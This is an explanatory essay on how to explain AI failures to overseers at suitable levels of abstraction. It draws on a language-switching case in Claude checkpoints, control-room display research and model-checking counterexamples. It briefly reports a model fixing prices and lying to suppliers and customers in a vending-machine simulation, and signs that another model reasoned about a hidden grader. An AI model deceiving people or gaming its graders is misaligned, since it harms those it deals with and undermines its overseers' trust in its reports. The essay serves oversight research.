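# Choosing the level of abstraction at which AI failures are explained to overseers

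## What does it mean to explain an AI failure at one level rather than another?

Explaining an AI failure means telling someone what an AI system did wrong, and why, well enough for them to decide what to do next. An engineer can accurately describe a chatbot's bad answer as a customer left without help, as a pattern across thousands of prompts, or as a defect in the training data. These explanations differ in their level of abstraction, meaning which facts about the failure they include and which they leave out.

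*The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, defines a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed range of values, plus a statement of which feature of the system it stands for. In Floridi's wine example, a taster records colour, acidity and fruit, a buyer records maker, vintage and price, and a cellar manager records serving temperature and how many bottles remain. No description is truer than the others, but the choice of observables determines which questions each can answer, so nobody can work out the price from the acidity.

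### Overseers and the messages they receive

An overseer is a person or body with authority to change, restrict or stop an AI system, such as an operator, a deployment lead, an engineer, a safety committee or a regulator. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), once AI agents carry out long chains of actions, humans can no longer approve each step and have to make their decisions at defined points. At those points, overseers depend heavily on what other people tell them about failures, mostly through red-team findings, interpretability results or incident reports.

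The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic search by dedicated people for a system's vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. A finding is a failure, or a tendency to fail, that testers report to an overseer. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), findings depend a good deal on what testers were told to look for, so a short list of reported harms in some area is evidence about the instructions as well as about the model.

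Testers also find failures while measuring something else. Andon Labs had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, run a simulated vending-machine business, mainly to see how capable it was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Andon saw price-fixing, lies to suppliers, and lies to customers about refunds. These descriptions use task vocabulary, the words of the overseer's own trade. Andon also supplied some of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, in which it weighs a $3.50 refund against the bother of answering more emails. In response, Anthropic warned developers to take more care than with earlier models when a prompt tells Opus 4.6 to maximise one narrow measure of success.

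Interpretability researchers examine what happens inside a model. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, at each point. A feature is a direction or unit in those activations that researchers have matched with a recognisable concept, such as Russia or deception. Descriptions in internal terms are about activations, features or what the model represents. People deciding whether to release a model now see interpretability results fairly routinely. In one example from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers examining Claude Opus 4.8 during its training found signs that the model was reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

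Incident reports describe harm or near misses from systems already in use. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists them among the practices that the international report recommends for gathering more evidence.

### One failure at five levels

While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.6, early checkpoints (saved snapshots of the unfinished model) sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language even though the prompt was entirely in English. In the sample Anthropic published, the model replied in Russian to a person who said they felt like dying and were drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room.

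The first level is the effect on the user. Someone in distress wrote in English and got back a text they perhaps could not read. An operator or a safety committee can use this description without knowing anything about AI, and it is reason enough to keep such a checkpoint away from the public. But they cannot tell from it how many other people the failure would reach.

For that they need to know the behaviour and its failure condition, the class of situations in which the failure occurs. Anthropic's published condition is loose, specifying only early versions, some environments and prompts wholly in English. A deployment lead who had to restrict a model like this would also want a rate and a type of prompt. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the sample,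 and the model still replied in Russian. This rules out the mention of vodka as the condition, which a hurried reader of the transcript might well have assumed it was. Anyone able to send the model a prompt could have run that check.

The next description concerns what the model seemed to assume. It came from a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into English text (the system card calls it an "activation oracle"). At the word "sitting", before vodka is mentioned, the tool's output was that the text "signals a user message in broken English, likely translated from Russian". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the model as fixated on the idea that the user was a non-native speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. "Assume" and "fixated" are shorthand, since the researchers' evidence was generated text about the model's state at each word. This description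 is very useful to an engineer looking for the cause, but much less useful to an operator. An instruction to reply in the language of the prompt might have helped, but that is a guess.

A failure can also be explained in terms of the model's activations. A feature tied to Russia, which pushes the model's output towards words like "Russia" and "Moscow", became active on "next", the sixth word of the message. Interpretability researchers can use this to check the tool's English readings against a separate method, and an engineer might use such a feature to trigger an alarm. A regulator could not base a decision on it alone.

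The last level is the training origin. Some of the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate example replies, were malformed. Their prompts had been translated into English from another language, but their replies were still in the original language. The engineers responsible for the data can repair or remove those examples. A safety committee may want the same description as grounds for believing that the next checkpoint will behave correctly.

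### From the assumed Russian speaker to the faulty data

The investigators examined five transcripts in which the model switched into Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and searched the tool's output for names of languages. In each transcript, the language of the eventual reply appeared in the output well before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The representation of that language also persisted, and it often appeared before the prompt contained any plausible cue. A sensible guess about the user's background would require some evidence, so the investigators suspected that something in training had gone wrong, which led them to the data.

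Training would reward a model for guessing a user's "real" language from faint traces in English prose if the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. The model can predict the reply in such an example only if it works out which language the prompt came from. The researchers formed this hypothesis and later found training data that matched it.

This is good detective work, but finding a match falls a little short of demonstrating the cause. A root cause is one whose removal would prevent the failure from recurring, so the direct test would be to retrain without the bad examples and see whether the switching stops. The paper says that the data corroborated the hypothesis, while Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the plain-language summary released the same day, says outright that the data caused the behaviour. The internal description helped, but the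 investigators may not have needed it. The behaviour alone might have suggested searching the training set for English prompts with non-English replies, and that search should have turned up the same examples.

Engineers have long used a similar but shorter set of levels. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as a deviation of the delivered service from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. Under these definitions, the Russian reply is the failure, the early representation of a Russian speaker is the error, and the malformed examples are the fault. However, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard in which an error can be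 a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software, so the error comes before the fault. An overseer who reads "error" in two reports may therefore be reading about different stages in the chain of causes.

Investigators also don't have to work through the levels in order. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical machinery that runs it. The paper describes work by McCoy and colleagues, who started from the training objective, predicting the next piece of text, and reasoned that a model should do worse when the right answer is a rare piece of text. The prediction held for GPT-4, now an old model, which counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time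 when it was 29, which is rarer in text. They found this failure condition by reasoning from training, without examining any activations, and someone using the model to count things could act on it.

### Vocabulary, detail and scope

Part of the difficulty lies in the word "level". In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) it marks where a failure arises: in a technical component, an operational loop, an agent's conduct, or the arrangements for governing it. That is a different matter from how someone describes the failure, since an engineer can describe trouble in any of those places in task words or in internal ones. And when people ask for a "higher-level" description they may be asking for a change of vocabulary, for less detail, or for a class of cases in place of one instance. These are separate choices. The language-switching case supplies a description for every pairing of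 vocabulary with scope:

| | One instance | A class of cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Task vocabulary** | A user in distress wrote in English and got a reply in Russian. | Early checkpoints sometimes answer wholly English prompts in another language. |
| **Internal terms** | A feature tied to Russia became active on the word "next", before any mention of vodka. | In five transcripts, the model represented the language of its reply well before using it. |

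The explanation in any cell can be more or less detailed. The top-left one could be the full transcript or five words. An overseer who asks for something "less technical" and gets only something shorter may lose the failure condition, even though it could have been stated in task vocabulary. One who asks for the big picture can easily get a single vivid case instead. In formal methods, the branch of engineering that checks systems against mathematical requirements, a concrete run that breaks a stated requirement is called a counterexample. If the requirement is that the model reply in the language of the prompt, one Russian reply to a prompt in another language proves that the requirement does not always hold, but not how often it fails.

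Floridi calls levels of description nested when the more detailed one contains everything in the other, as a description of a traffic light by wavelength contains "red, amber or green". A taster's and a buyer's descriptions of a wine are not nested, because neither can be recovered from the other. The levels at which AI failures are explained are mostly like the wine descriptions. A complete account of the malformed training data does not include the person awake at three in the morning. So a more technical description need not be more complete, and a committee that read only about the data and thought it understood the risk would be making what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls an abstraction error, which means treating a partial or simplified unit of analysis as if it were enough to judge the whole.

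A badly chosen level can also make an orderly process look random. Floridi imagines watching a chess game but seeing only along the files, the columns that run from one player to the other. Pieces vanish for no visible reason, and the game seems close to random. An observer who can also see along the ranks sees an ordinary game. Similarly, the description "sometimes answers in Russian" makes a model's failure look random until someone adds the training data.

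### Plain English about the inside of a model

The sentence "The user is a non-native speaker whose first language is really Russian" contains no technical terms, and a support manager could read it without help. It is still in internal terms, because it describes a state of the model. The manager might reasonably take it as a fact about the customer, conclude that the failure affects non-native speakers, and start checking accounts by nationality, none of which the investigation supports.

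One way to tell the two vocabularies apart is to ask what evidence would show a sentence to be false. The transcript is enough to check "the model replied in Russian to an English message". Checking "the model took the user for a Russian speaker" requires examining activations or running an experiment, however readable the sentence is. The tool's English can be wrong. Anthropic reports that on a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit, the tool produced the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Invented claims about a model's reasoning are harder to catch than invented quotations, which a reader can check against the original. Training rewards the tool when a second model can rebuild the activation from the English text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence may carry enough information for that while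 wrongly explaining what the activation does.

An explanation of an AI failure is faithful if it names what actually produced the behaviour, and actionable if it leads its reader to a decision they would not otherwise have made. An explanation can easily have one quality without the other. "It answered a suicidal user in Russian" could stop a release without naming any cause, while a correct account of the activations could have no effect on anyone's decision. An overseer would like an explanation with both qualities, but may have to settle for one. Which overseers can act on each description of a failure, and what does each description leave out?

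## What does an overseer need to know in order to act?

An overseer needs to know whatever would change their choice among the actions open to them. The right description of a failure therefore depends on who will read it and what they can do. An operator, who watches the system while it works, can discard a bad reply or switch the system off, but cannot retrain it. A regulator may be able to take a product off the market, but will not be there to catch a mistake as it happens.

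Powers differ between organisations and between countries. A fairly typical division is this:

| Overseer | What they can do | What they need to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Reject or correct an output, take over the task, stop the system | Whether this output is wrong, and how to recognise the next one |
| Deployment lead | Narrow the system's permissions, require human approval, return to an earlier version | In which situations the failure occurs, how often, and at what cost |
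| Engineer | Change the instructions, the documents the system consults, the training data or the model | The cause, in enough detail to choose between repairs |
| Safety committee | Delay a release, attach conditions to it, order more tests | How bad the failure is, how far it reaches, and whether a repair is likely to hold |
| Regulator | Demand information, order a correction, restrict or withdraw a product, where the law allows | Whether the provider broke a rule, how many people the failure affected, and whether it could happen elsewhere |

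Only the engineer needs the cause as such, though a safety committee may ask for it as grounds for trusting a repair.

### What makes an explanation actionable

Interpretability researchers have been debating how useful their findings are to anyone else. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging the field's work by the decisions it makes possible. They call work that explains a model actionable if its insights "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". The decisions must serve a goal outside interpretability research, so removing a batch of bad training data would count but writing a second paper about the same circuit would not.

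Explanations of AI failures can be graded on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the recommended action is specified, from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to an exact specification. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. The account of the language-switching failure in Claude Opus 4.6 does well on concreteness, since an engineer can use it to identify which examples to repair. It does less well on validation because it lacks a retraining test.

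Under this definition, an explanation can be actionable even if it leads to the wrong action. A mistaken explanation of a failure, stated confidently, can easily lead an engineer to change something they would otherwise have left alone. Validation is therefore the more important of the two dimensions for an overseer.

Orgad and colleagues also match each audience with the kind of explanation it can use. Developers need analysis of individual data points and methods for changing behaviour, while the engineers who deploy a model need explanations of its errors. Domain experts need explanations tied to the features they already reason about. A radiologist, for example, wants to know whether a diagnosis rested on clinically relevant features, and a list of influential pixels doesn't show this. End users need a rationale in everyday terms, and policymakers and auditors need summaries of the whole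 system. Explanations in terms of a model's internals can be unhelpful even to engineers, and the paper's example of an unhelpful finding for a developer is "layers 7 and 9 interact together".

By this standard a good deal of interpretability work falls short. Reviewers flagged 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability as insufficiently actionable. That figure is hard to generalise from, because it is inflated by counting any paper that a single reviewer complained about, but also lowered by a pool of submitters who have presumably thought about usefulness more than most. More telling evidence in the paper comes from AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering a model's behaviour. An engineer who can make the same repair by rewriting a prompt has little reason to wait for an explanation of the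 model's activations.

Explaining failures in terms of training has also had successes. Agia and colleagues, working on robot learning, traced which training demonstrations were hurting performance and got state-of-the-art results using only 33% of the original data. Their explanation is about as concrete and well validated as this kind can be, and the people who could act on it were those who controlled the data.

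### When is an explanation detailed enough?

A "system-level summary" for a regulator could be one line or forty pages. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, can be used to decide how much detail is enough. An explanation sorts the possible causes of a failure into groups. For instance, "Something was wrong with the training data" puts every kind of bad training example into one group and all other causes into another. The explanation is detailed enough for a particular overseer if, within each group, the same action is best whichever cause is the real one.

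The same idea puts a figure on what an explanation is worth. Write g for a group of causes, P(g) for its probability and a for an action. An overseer who has the explanation and uses it well can expect a payoff of

Σ P(g) × maxₐ E[payoff of a | g]

The overseer's expected payoff with the explanation is the sum, over all groups, of each group's probability times the expected payoff of the best action for that group. The value of the explanation is the difference between this sum and the payoff the overseer could have expected without the explanation.

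Suppose a shop's AI agent has been issuing improper refunds, and an engineer considers four causes equally likely. The agent's instructions may be wrong, or it may be retrieving misleading documents, such as an expired returns policy. The other two possible causes are bad training examples, either of refunds given to anyone who complained twice or of refunds with the wrong purchase date. Retraining on cleaned data would fix either problem. The engineer has time for only one repair. The right one is worth 100, and a wrong one is worth 0.

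With no explanation, the engineer should retrain, which is right in two of the four cases and has an expected value of 50. An explanation that distinguishes between instructions, documents and training raises the expected value to 100. Distinguishing between the two kinds of bad example adds nothing, because the engineer would retrain either way.

An explanation can also eliminate some possible causes of a failure without helping an engineer choose a repair. Suppose the wrong instruction and one kind of bad example both date from March, while the misleading documents and the other kind of bad example date from June. Learning that the fault entered in March rules out two of the four possible causes, but the remaining two need different repairs, and the engineer has no reason to choose one repair over the other.

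| What the engineer learns | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ½ × 100 | 50 |
| Whether the fault dates from March or June | ½ × 50 + ½ × 50 | 50 |
| Whether the fault lies in the training | ½ × 100 + ½ × 50 | 75 |
| Which of the three repairs is right | ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 100 + ½ × 100 | 100 |
| Which of the four causes is real | ¼ × 100, four times | 100 |

Suppose the same explanations go to a shift supervisor who can only require human approval for refunds. Approval catches improper refunds equally well whatever their cause, so if it is worth 70 in one case, it is worth 70 in all four, and every row of the table comes to 70. Knowing the cause therefore doesn't help the supervisor, but knowing that every improper refund was above $200 would, because they could then let smaller refunds through unchecked. The supervisor can state and use this failure condition without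 knowing anything about models.

The example favors explanations in two ways. First, it assumes that the explanation is true. If the explanation names the right repair only 80% of the time, an engineer who follows it can expect 80, and if it is right less than half the time, they would do better to ignore it and retrain. An unfaithful explanation can therefore be worse than none, at least for a reader who trusts it. Second, the example allows only one attempt. In practice, an engineer can often correct an instruction in a few minutes and see what happens. When trying repairs is quick and safe, an explanation saves only the time that failed attempts would take.

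*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) sets out a general framework of this kind and distinguishes three meanings of an explanation's value. The first is the best that anyone could do with it, which is 100 for the three-way explanation above. The second is what it adds to what people would have achieved anyway. An engineer who always checks the instructions first can already expect 75, so the explanation adds 25 for them instead of 50. The third is the effect that giving people the explanation actually has on their decisions. This effect can only be measured by experiment, and engineers who don't believe the explanation or don't finish reading it will lower the result.

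### Contrast and proportion

Philosophers and psychologists have studied the same problem without using payoffs. In a 2019 review of research on how people explain things to each other, the computer scientist Tim Miller emphasised that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, and they often don't state the alternative.

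The right explanation of a failure depends on which alternative the overseer has in mind. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied to a distressed user in Russian. If an overseer asks why it used Russian rather than English, the answer is that its training data paired English prompts with replies in other languages. If the overseer asks why it used Russian rather than Korean, the malformed data doesn't fully explain this, since it also led to replies in Korean. The explanation must include what the model picked up from that particular message. If the overseer asks why the reply came from an early checkpoint and not the released model, the answer concerns testing and release decisions, which a regulator may care about more than the other two answers. An overseer who asks one of these questions and gets the answer to another will find the report evasive, even if every word in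 it is true.

Contrast helps to identify what a reader is asking, but it does not determine how specific the answer should be. The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning it should include enough to produce the effect and nothing superfluous. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's scarlet color was sufficient, but its redness is the better explanation, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red. James Woodward understands causes as things one could change to change something else. He similarly holds that a good description of a cause shows which changes to it would alter the effect and doesn't suggest that other changes would.

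By this test, "the training data contained bad Russian examples" is too narrow an explanation of the language switching, since the model also switched into Spanish and Arabic. "The training data was poor" is too broad, because most defects in training data would not have caused the switching. "Some prompts had been translated into English but their replies had not" is about right.

However, proportionality concerns the fit between a cause and its effect, and an overseer also has to consider what they can do. The two kinds of bad example in the refund case lead to the same refunds, so proportionality gives no reason to distinguish them. But if the shop had bought one kind from a supplier whose contract it could end, the deployment lead would want to know which kind was responsible. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, make this complaint about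 an existing method for grouping low-level causes automatically. The method merges some causes that are worth distinguishing in practice and separates others that aren't. Their replacement takes account of what the person using the groups stands to gain. This seems the better rule for overseers, with proportionality as a fallback when nobody yet knows who will have to act.

### Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy

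Industrial engineers faced a version of this problem long before AI, in the control rooms of power stations and chemical plants. They usually gave every sensor its own dial. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, illustrate the problem with this practice by imagining someone who has to tie their shoes by typing commands to two robotic arms. The person cannot see the shoes and relies on fifteen meters showing the coordinates of the laces, the arms and the shoe. The meters provide everything needed for the ordinary task in some form, but the person would struggle to notice that a lace had snapped. An operator who received a model's raw activations would have much the same difficulty noticing a failure.

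The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's answer was to describe a plant at several levels and to let operators move between them. Rasmussen and Lind (1981), in *Coping with complexity*, distinguish five:

- **Functional purpose:** what the plant is for, such as its production and control objectives.
- **Abstract function:** flows of mass, energy and information through the plant.
- **Generalised function:** standard processes such as heat transfer, whatever equipment carries them out.
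- **Physical function:** the electrical, mechanical or chemical working of particular components.
- **Physical form:** what the parts look like, what they consist of and where they are.

If a pump is moving water, the description one level up gives the reason (a reservoir needs filling) and the description one level down gives the means (a motor is turning). Moving up removes detail but also adds the principles by which the parts work together. For example, a description of one valve can't show that the plant is taking in less energy than it gives out. Rasmussen and Lind also distinguish abstraction from aggregation, which is whether a description covers a bolt, a subsystem or the whole plant. People tend to change both together but can change either alone, much as an overseer can ask for plainer vocabulary without asking for less detail.

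In this scheme, causes of malfunction travel upwards, from a worn part to a missed production target, while requirements travel downwards, from the target to what each part must do. An operator finds a fault by locating the mismatch between them. When something goes wrong, Rasmussen and Lind would have the operator start at the top, by judging the consequences for safety and production and deciding whether to put the plant into a safer state. The operator then considers whether other equipment can take over, and searches for the basic cause last.

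That order also works well for AI. The shop can suspend automatic refunds once it knows that customers are getting money they aren't owed, and can have its staff handle refunds again once it knows which ones are affected. It can make both decisions without waiting for the engineer. So the same overseer may need different levels of explanation at different times, and an explanation of the cause given with the first alarm may be a distraction.

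The hierarchy itself transfers less well to AI models. Plant designers chose each pump for a reason, so its purpose is on record. Nobody assigned purposes to the features in a trained model, so researchers have to infer what they do. The hierarchy also describes a system as it runs, which leaves no obvious place for the training data that shaped the model. *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* argues, with examples from power plants, that the hierarchy has methodological and conceptual problems even there.

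### Experiments with a simulated plant

For a decade, the idea was supported only by argument and observation. Vicente (1991), in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, reviewed the literature and found no experiment that compared a display based on the hierarchy with any other kind.

Vicente's *Memory recall in a process control system* (1992) reports such a comparison. Participants watched a simulated plant that supplied water to two reservoirs and had to keep one at 40°C and the other at 20°C. One display showed 16 physical variables, such as valve settings and temperatures. The other added 18 functional variables, including flow rates and the balance of mass and energy in each reservoir, and showed any imbalance as a sloping line. Twelve participants were graduate students in mechanical or nuclear engineering, whom Vicente counted as experts in the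 theory. The other twelve were graduate students who had never majored in science or engineering.

Every participant used both displays. Each trial lasted 25 to 30 seconds, during which the plant either ran normally, developed a single fault such as a leak or a blocked valve, or behaved in a scrambled way that broke the laws of physics. The screen then went blank, and the participants had to estimate all 34 variables and diagnose what had happened.

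Eleven of the 12 experts did better on exact diagnosis with the fuller display, which showed functional as well as physical variables, and none did worse. Of the novices, 7 did better and 4 did worse, a difference that chance could easily produce. Participants remembered the physical variables less accurately with the fuller display. But accurate diagnosis was associated with better memory for the functional variables, and not reliably with memory for the physical ones. People seem to have found the faults more by understanding flows and balances than by remembering valve settings.

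The fuller display had more variables, better graphics and higher levels of description, and the experiment cannot show which of these helped. The evidence that experts gained more than novices is also mixed. One statistical analysis found a difference between the groups, while another found that the fuller display helped overall and that both groups benefited about equally. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that overseers always do better with less to look at, and it suggests that a higher-level description helps most when the reader knows the principles behind it.

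Later studies mostly support this. Vicente, Christoffersen and Pereklita (1995), in *Supporting operator problem solving through ecological interface design*, found that people who diagnosed faults well with the fuller display tended to start at a high level of abstraction and work down, as Rasmussen and Lind had recommended. In a six-month study, *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, a display of this type helped people detect faults faster, diagnose them more accurately and correct them faster, though individuals differed a great deal. *Ecological Interface Design*, an air traffic control experiment with sixteen participants, is closer to AI oversight because it studied how controllers judge whether to trust a machine's decisions. Controllers who could see how the system's goals related to individual aircraft were better at detecting failed sensors, especially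 in complex traffic.

None of these experiments involved a neural network, and they tested displays that people watch continuously, whereas most overseers of AI read a report after the event. The experiments support the fairly modest claim that people find faults better when they can connect a system's purpose to its parts than when they see the parts alone.

### Failures that nobody has planned for

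The refund calculation needs a list of possible causes and a list of actions. When a failure is of a new kind, nobody may have either. Orgad and colleagues report a related point from the interpretability researcher David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven work on the grounds that nobody can yet predict which techniques will support useful action. They largely accept this, and ask only that the field keep track of usefulness, without requiring it of every project.

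The language-switching case gives Bau some support. When the first Russian reply appeared, presumably nobody had thought of repairing the examples whose prompts were translated. The investigation led to both that repair and the explanation, so an earlier estimate of its value, based only on the actions then available, would have been too low.

But an overseer who faces a new failure can still stop the system, go back to an earlier version, cut its permissions or require approval before anyone knows the cause. These actions require a description of the effect and, if possible, the failure condition. It also helps if investigators are allowed to answer "none of these". Suppose there is one chance in five that the refunds have a cause nobody has thought of, in which case suspending refunds would be worth 30 and the three known repairs would be worth nothing. The engineer can expect 80 if investigators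 have to name one of the three repairs, and 86 if they may report that the cause is unknown, because the engineer can then suspend refunds instead of making a useless repair.

In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested whether a display can help people with events they have not prepared for. Six licensed crews from a nuclear power plant worked in a realistic simulator of their own type of plant, using a traditional display, an improved version of it, or one based on Rasmussen's hierarchy. In half the scenarios they could solve the problem by following plant procedures, and in the other half no procedure applied. An expert scored what the operators did before and after the first alarm.

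The hierarchy-based display gave a marked advantage in one situation, monitoring before the alarm when no procedure applied. It made little difference once the crews had to deal with the problem, although the theory had predicted that it would help. The sample was small, at six crews. The events were also new only to the operators, since the experimenters had written out the best responses in advance for scoring, so the study did not test the harder case of a failure that is new to everyone.

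An explanation at a well-chosen level of abstraction may help an overseer notice an unfamiliar failure but not repair it. The repair may depend on a distinction that seemed pointless when the first report was written, such as which of two kinds of bad example the agent learned from. If the report's summary merged the two kinds, a reader can't recover the distinction from it, though an engineer who still has the transcripts, the training data and the saved checkpoint can look for it there.

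## How is a verifier's counterexample made usable by engineers?

An explanation of a failure can also include too much. A model checker, a program that tests a design against a requirement, outputs the value of every variable at every step when the design fails. Researchers have worked for more than two decades on making that output usable by engineers. Their methods are a useful precedent for AI, although the designs they work with are far easier to read than a neural network.

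### Model checking and a lift that moves with its door open

A model checker needs a model of the system and a requirement. The model consists of variables, their possible starting values, and rules for how the values can change from one step to the next. A state gives every variable a value. Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, eventually or at the next step. The checker searches the states that the system can reach. If it completes the search without finding a violation, it has proved that the model meets the requirement. If it finds a violation, it outputs a counterexample, which is a sequence of states from a possible starting state to the violation.

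Take an invented lift. When someone calls it, the controller orders the door to close, and one step later it starts the motor. The door closes during that step unless something is blocking the doorway. The requirement is that the lift never moves with its door open:

AG ¬(door = open ∧ motor ≠ off)

Here A means "on all paths" and G means "at every step". A checker could return this run:

| State | Floor | Door | Motor | Call | Close order | Doorway | Fan |
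|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | open | off | none | no | clear | off |
| 2 | 0 | open | off | 1 | yes | clear | on |
| 3 | 0 | closed | up | 1 | no | clear | on |
| 4 | 1 | open | off | none | no | clear | on |
| 5 | 1 | open | off | 2 | yes | blocked | on |
| 6 | 1 | open | up | 2 | no | blocked | on |

State 6 breaks the requirement. Real output is usually harder to read than this, partly because some checkers print only the values that have changed since the previous state. *A Language for Explaining Counterexamples* (Moreira and Campos, 2024) gives the example of a washing machine that must either have an error code of 0 or be in its error state. Overloading the drum sets the code to 4 and puts the machine in the error state. When someone takes out some laundry, the machine leaves the error state to check its door, but the code stays at 4. This breaks the requirement, but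 the printout of the final state doesn't show the code because it hasn't changed.

Only a few of the 42 values in the lift's table matter to an engineer. These are the last two states without the floor, call and fan, and with the important values in bold:

| State | Close order | Doorway | Door | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **yes** | **blocked** | open | off |
| 6 (violation) | no | blocked | **open** | **up** |

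In the engineer's terms, the motor can start while something is holding the door open, because the controller never checks that the door has closed. The counterexample run shows the motor starting with the door held open, but someone had to read the controller's rules to find the cause.

In *A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2021) call counterexamples only the symptoms of faults. They add that raw counterexamples are long and cryptic, that many of the states and variables in them are unrelated to the violation, and that engineers have to search for the fault by hand.

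### Shorter runs and similar runs

The lift's trip to floor 1 is irrelevant to the failure. A checker that tries every run of one step, then every run of two steps, and so on will find a shortest counterexample. The lift's shortest counterexample has three states: the door is open on the ground floor, someone blocks it after a call, and the motor starts. A checker that follows one path as far as possible before trying another can return a much longer run.

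Tools can also remove variables. If the run would break the requirement whatever the fan was doing, the tool can leave the fan out. Some form of shortening is by far the most common treatment. Kaleeswaran and colleagues found it in 38 of the 54 publications that process the counterexample before displaying it. One method they describe lets engineers watch the counterexample shrink and stop the search when they find it short enough.

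But a longer run is sometimes more informative than the shortest one. In states 2 and 3 of the longer run, the controller gives the same order with the doorway clear, and the door closes as it should. An engineer can see what went wrong by comparing those states with states 5 and 6, which the three-state run doesn't allow because it has no normal departure.

Some tools supply the comparison themselves by computing the successful run most similar to the failing one. For the lift, that run differs from the failing one in three values: the doorway is clear in states 5 and 6, and the door is closed in state 6. A run with no call from floor 2 would also pass, but it differs in four values: the call in both states, the close order in state 5 and the motor in state 6.

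Which successful run counts as nearest depends on how the engineer built the model. If the model had a second sensor that registered the obstruction, the run with the clear doorway would differ in five values, and the nearest success would be the run in which nobody called, which is a much less useful explanation. The tool measures similarity in variables, and an engineer may not be able to do anything about a small difference in variables.

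Other methods compare many failing runs with many passing ones and extract the sequences of actions that distinguish them. Another method divides a single run into stretches where progress towards the error was unavoidable and stretches where a different choice might have prevented it. An operator could use this division directly, since it shows when there was still time to intervene.

### Causes, components and sentences

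Several tools that mark the causes of a violation use a definition of cause by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, a value is a cause if changing it, possibly while holding some other values fixed, would have prevented the violation. The blocked doorway, the close order and the call from floor 2 all qualify, although making the lift ignore calls would not be an acceptable repair.

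Marking the values behind a violation helps most when the requirement compares several runs. *Visual Analysis of Hyperproperties for Understanding Model Checking Results* (Horak, Coenen and colleagues) describes a system that grants two processes access to a shared resource and must not favour either. A single run can't show favouritism, so the counterexample is a pair of runs, and even in this small example the raw output takes 140 lines. The paper's tool, HyperVis, highlights the values that contributed to the violation in the formula, the system diagram and both runs. Six people tried it in feedback sessions and responded positively, but their response does not measure how well they understood the failures.

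Engineers repair components and requirements, so they also need to trace the counterexample's states to the component or requirement at fault. One way is to use contracts, which state what each component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. In the lift example, the door's contract guarantees that it will close within one step if the doorway is clear. The motor controller's contract assumes that the door will have closed one step after the order, with no condition about the doorway. An engineer who compares the two clauses can easily see the fault, which is that the controller relies on the door closing even when the doorway is blocked.

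The checker establishes only that the model and the requirement conflict. Sometimes the requirement needs correcting, as Moreira and Campos point out. If the lift had a maintenance mode in which technicians moved it slowly with the door open, it would break the same rule, and the engineer should probably add an exception. The model can also be at fault, because a model that leaves out too much can produce counterexamples that the real system cannot.

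The last step is to put the explanation into sentences. Moreira and Campos do this with templates that match the logical form of a requirement and have gaps for values from the counterexample. A small dictionary turns expressions such as "error = 0" into phrases such as "no error is currently occurring". Somebody has to write the templates and the dictionary for each kind of system, and when no template matches, the user gets no explanation.

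Of the 116 publications that Kaleeswaran and colleagues reviewed, 54 use diagrams or other graphics to present counterexamples and 17 use text. Graphics can mislead, however, and the review describes a railway signalling project whose researchers considered animating the counterexamples but chose text instead. Viewers of an animation would have seen two trains on the same stretch of track and might have assumed that this was the error, when it was not necessarily one.

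### Choosing the fewest sentences for a robot's plan

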